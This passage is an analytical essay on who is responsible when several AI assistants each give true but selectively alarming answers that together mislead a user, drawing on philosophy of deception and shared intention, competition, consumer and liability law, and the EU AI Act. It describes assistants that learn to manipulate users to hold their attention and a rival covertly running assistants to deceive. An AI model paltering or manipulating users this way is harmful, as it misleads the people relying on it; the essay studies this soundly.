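The answer differs across three versions of her case. The additive is harmless in all three. In the manufacturer case, a rival company secretly runs all five assistants under different names and tells each one to describe a different alarming study. The developers of the underlying models don't know about the plan. In the attention case, five unconnected companies train their assistants to hold users' attention, and each assistant learns that alarming studies hold it best. In the repetition case, one assistant happens to pick an alarming study, and the other four find its answer and repeat it in good faith.

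### Whether anyone intended the false belief

In 2023, Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli proposed a definition of deception that can apply to AI systems without assuming that they have minds. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. An agent S deceives a target T about a claim if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
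2. T falsely believes the claim, and
3. S does not believe the claim.

Belief and intention here refer to patterns of behaviour. T believes a claim if T acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. S intends an outcome if S acts in order to bring it about, and so would be willing to act differently if the outcome were guaranteed.

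Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a weak defender earns 1 point for retreating and 2 points for not being attacked. The attacker attacks only if the defender retreats, so the defender earns 2 points by standing its ground and 1 by retreating. If it were certain that no attack would come, it would retreat and earn 3. It stands its ground to prevent the attack, so it intends to prevent it.

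The conditions don't mention whether S's statements are true, so the definition covers paltering. Applied to the woman, it gives these results:

| Party | Intentionally causes a decision of hers | Believes the additive is harmful | Deceives her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Yes, to stop buying | No | Yes |
| An assistant following its instruction | No | No | No |
| An assistant trained to hold attention | Yes, to keep reading | No | Yes, if she reads on because she is alarmed |
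| An assistant repeating another in good faith | No | Possibly | No |

The result for the attention case is surprising because each assistant aims only to keep her reading, and none aims to give her a false belief. But the first condition concerns her decision rather than her belief, so the formal definition is wider than the ordinary idea of deliberately causing a false belief.

In another respect, this test of intent is too narrow. Suppose five assistants each describe an alarming study because they want her to stop buying the additive, which she will do once she is 75% sure it is harmful. If one of them described a reassuring study instead, the other four would still bring her to 77%. Wanting her to stop therefore gives no single assistant a reason to choose an alarming study, so by this test none of them intends her to stop. If the alternative is to describe all twenty studies, the test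 finds that each of them does. The result depends on the alternative chosen, as it does for measures of causal share.

An investigator could avoid this problem by treating the five as one agent. Sahbane and colleagues use a definition under which an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If one assistant in a planned group fell silent, another might take over its study, whereas separately trained assistants would carry on as before. Checking for this difference would test for a group's intention without finding one in any member, but it requires an experiment on the assistants.

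*AI Deception*, a 2025 survey, defines deception without referring to intention. A signal counts as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. This definition easily covers the attention case but leaves out the honest repeaters, who gain nothing. The survey presents it as a complement to definitions based on intention. That seems right, because a harmful effect is a good reason to change an assistant but a weaker reason to blame someone for it.

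### Whether the group shared an intention

*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) lists five conditions that make several people's actions something they do together. Each participant intends that they all carry out the action. Each intends this to happen partly through the others' intentions, and through plans that fit together and respond to one another. Each will keep the intention only as long as the others do. The participants can know all this about one another.

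Five managers who secretly agreed to alarm the public would meet these conditions, since the last one requires them to be open only with one another. None of the three versions of the woman's case meets them. In the manufacturer version, which is the most blameworthy, the assistants have no information about one another, so they share no intention, and the only intention is the manufacturer's.

The attention case resembles an example from John Searle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Shared Agency*. The graduates of a business school each pursue their own interests, believing that this will help humanity. They have similar aims and expect a common result, but they are not acting together.

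A group that fails Bratman's conditions might still share an intention in some other way, because he offers them as sufficient, not necessary. He also allows the more complicated parts of the intentions to be implicit, as dispositions to respond to others, so AI agents that reliably adjusted to one another might come close to qualifying without ever stating a plan. Margaret Gilbert's rival account is stricter. It requires participants to openly express their readiness to commit themselves jointly, and none can withdraw without the others' agreement. Tacit collusion would not qualify, because the participants never express that readiness.

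Other philosophers, including Philip Pettit, argue that a group can have a mind of its own. In one example, three colleagues will take a train only if it is safe, quick and scenic. Each thinks the train fails a different condition, so all three oppose taking it. But two of the three accept each condition, so a group that votes on the conditions separately will take the train. A panel of AI agents that voted this way could publish a conclusion that none of its members had reached. Critics reply that the members' intention to follow the procedure explains the result without a group mind. Choosing the procedure may be enough to make someone answerable for the result.

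### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to hold any official responsible for a decision because many contributed to it. He proposed judging each person by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

People can make excuses under both criteria. One excuse, which Thompson (2017) discusses in *Designing Responsibility*, is that someone else would have done the same. If this excused one person, it would excuse everyone, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of the other sufficient causes. Under this test, a company in the attention case could not excuse itself on the grounds that the other four assistants would have alarmed the woman anyway.

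The other common excuse is ignorance. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm by learning machines whose behaviour their makers could not foresee or control. Thompson's treatment of negligence narrows this gap, because an executive can be negligent without having foreseen a particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. A company that rewards its assistant for holding attention should expect the assistant to favour alarming material, even if the company could not have predicted which study the assistant would choose.

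In the attention case, each of the five companies is responsible for how it trained its assistant and for failing to check the result. But their faults may still seem small beside the harm if millions of people come to believe something false. Thompson accepts that individual blame can fall short of the harm in this way. Blaming only the organisation has its own drawback, because it treats careful and careless members alike.

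*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests corporate law as a model, since courts can hold a firm liable as a single entity without dividing the blame among its employees. It concludes that the problem is tractable for groups of agents. This is convincing for the manufacturer case, where there is a company to sue, but five competitors don't form a company and have no common management. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly notes that groups of agents lack the chain of command that settles ultimate responsibility in a human organisation.

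Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance and blaming them if they fail to correct a flawed structure. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, and he admits that these requirements conflict. For assistants from competing companies, the overseer would have to be a regulator or an industry body with access to all of them.

### True but misleading statements

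Several areas of law already treat some true statements as wrongful. In American securities law, Rule 10b-5(b) forbids making untrue statements of important facts and leaving out important facts when the omission makes a speaker's statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab* (2024), investors complained that Macquarie had not disclosed how a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel would affect a subsidiary's business. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, where a company has kept silent. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

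An assistant that answers "Is this additive harmful?" by describing one alarming study is more like the second child, because what it left out changes the meaning of its answer. But securities law protects people who trade securities, so it would not help the woman. It also requires fraudulent intent or, in most American courts, recklessness.

Consumer law applies more widely and usually doesn't require intent. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers practices whose overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even when the information is factually correct. It also covers omitting information that consumers need for an informed decision. The US Federal Trade Commission similarly judges an advertisement by the net impression it leaves.

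These rules could apply to each assistant separately. If an assistant had found all twenty studies and mentioned only an alarming one, its company might be liable for that omission whatever the other four assistants did. A claimant would not have to prove coordination. But if the assistant's search had returned only alarming studies, the claimant would find it harder to show that the company withheld anything.

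The manufacturer case is legally simpler because the directive bans traders from creating the impression that they are not acting for business purposes. Even if every report about the additive is true, a rival manufacturer that poses as five independent sources gives a false impression of who is speaking. Proving this requires evidence of who controls the assistants, but no judgement about the science.

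### Agreement and parallel conduct

Courts have the longest experience of telling joint conduct from mere similarity in competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so firms that independently charge similar prices do not break it. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must allege more than parallel conduct to suggest an agreement. EU law also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of an agreement but require some contact or common understanding.

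By this standard, the attention case is parallel conduct and the repetition case is innocent copying. The manufacturer case falls outside section 1 because a company cannot conspire with its own divisions, and an AI assistant is not a legal person that could agree to anything. Criminal conspiracy also generally requires a second person. The manufacturer could still face other charges, because the law can treat someone who acts through an innocent intermediary as having acted directly.

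Courts have recently applied these rules to software that competitors share. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a limit on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court may presume that agencies which knew of the message took part, unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. Developers of AI assistants could face the same presumption if they knew that someone had sent all the assistants the same hidden instruction and stayed silent.

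Using the same pricing software as a competitor is not enough on its own to violate antitrust law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by hotel guests against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. The guests did not allege that the program shared the hotels' confidential data. The US government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, did concern shared private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents.

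Legislators have begun to regulate shared pricing tools more directly. A California law in force since January 2026 bans the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and makes it easier to bring a claim without first ruling out independent action. A 2025 New York law bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that performs a coordinating function. A similar rule for assistants could ban undisclosed common instructions about what to tell users, which would cover the manufacturer case but not the attention case, where no common instruction exists.

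### When nobody can identify the responsible party

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired in the plaintiff's direction and a pellet hit his eye. He could not prove which of them had fired it. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could show that he had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court considered a drug that had caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made the drug, and a daughter could rarely find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to recover from each company in proportion to its market share.

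Suppose the woman lost $1,000 but no longer remembers which assistant misled her. Under the *Sindell* approach, a company that provided 40% of such answers would pay $400, unless it could prove that she had not used its assistant.

These rules fit her original case badly. Both hunters in *Summers* had been careless, and the plaintiff only lacked proof of which one had hit him. The woman knows which five assistants she consulted and what they told her, but she can't prove that any of them did something wrong. If only one company was at fault, *Summers* would be no basis for making the other four pay. The drug companies had also made essentially the same product, whereas two assistants may answer the same question quite differently.

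### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is the rule closest to the scenario. It bans supplying or using "an AI system" that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

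The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) interpret several of these terms broadly. Deceptive techniques can involve misleading as well as false information, and the guidelines cite a consumer law ruling that even accurate information may mislead. No human has to intend the manipulation, because a system may learn it in training. The prohibition could cover an assistant that learned to alarm users, unless the effect was incidental and its provider had taken suitable precautions.

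The requirement of significant harm is much harder to meet. Giving up a harmless additive would not meet it, but if the five assistants had instead frightened the woman into abandoning a heart medicine, the harm could easily be serious enough.

The guidelines' discussion of this ban does not address several systems acting together. It covers combinations of techniques, and it mentions a system's interdependencies and the cumulative effects of multiple actions as factors in judging the severity of a harm. A regulator could use these passages to consider all five assistants together. But the guidelines say the bans should be interpreted narrowly, and they exclude harm from external factors that a provider can neither control nor reasonably foresee. A company in the attention case would probably argue that its competitors' answers are such a factor. One alarming report raises the woman's probability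 only from 50% to 60%, so a regulator that examined each assistant separately might not find a material distortion in any of them.

The manufacturer would be in a weaker position because it uses all five assistants under its own authority and with the objective of misleading her. A regulator could also argue that five agents under one controller are a single AI system. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

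*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that because different parties develop, deploy and operate AI agents, none of them has a complete view of the risks, and that interaction between agents makes this worse. It calls the Act's narrow division of duties by role inadequate. Some suppliers of tools that agents rely on also fall outside the Act's main categories, which could matter if the alarming selection came from a search tool that all five assistants used.

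The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, and the guidelines are not binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the first proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, left the prohibited practices unchanged. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the final version, in force since that month, adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. These additions do not concern coordinated persuasion.

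### The cost of liability to honest developers

If fault is hard to prove, lawmakers could make companies liable without it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not a false belief or an unnecessary change of diet.

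It is also unclear whether a misleading answer makes an assistant defective. In 2021, the Court of Justice held under the previous directive that bad advice in a column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Courts may decide differently about an assistant because it is software.

Dividing liability among the companies can weaken each company's reason to take care. Suppose the expected harm to each user who consults all five assistants is 10 cents, and describing the whole literature costs a company an extra 3 cents per answer. One complete answer would prevent the harm, so it is worth having one company provide it. If the five companies shared the damages equally, each would save only 2 cents by spending 3, so none would do it. If each had to pay the full 10 cents, each would have a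 reason to act, but five complete answers would cost 15 cents to prevent 10 cents of harm. The extra answers would be less wasteful if many users consulted only one assistant.

Honest companies would also have to pay when their assistants all described alarming studies by chance or because they shared search results. A company facing such claims might stop its assistant from answering health questions, which would leave users with less information. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones. In the United States, liability for accurate statements outside advertising would face strong objections under the First Amendment.

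A narrower duty would burden honest developers less. A company could be liable if its assistant found the twelve reassuring studies but described only an alarming one, and not liable if the assistant reported how many studies it had found and how their results were split. The woman would not need to prove that anyone had coordinated, and a company could meet the duty without monitoring its competitors.

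This duty would cover the attention case if the assistants had found the other studies, but not if they were honest and their searches returned only alarming ones. If someone had deliberately filled the web with alarming studies, that person should be held liable. If the search results were one-sided by accident, perhaps nobody should be.
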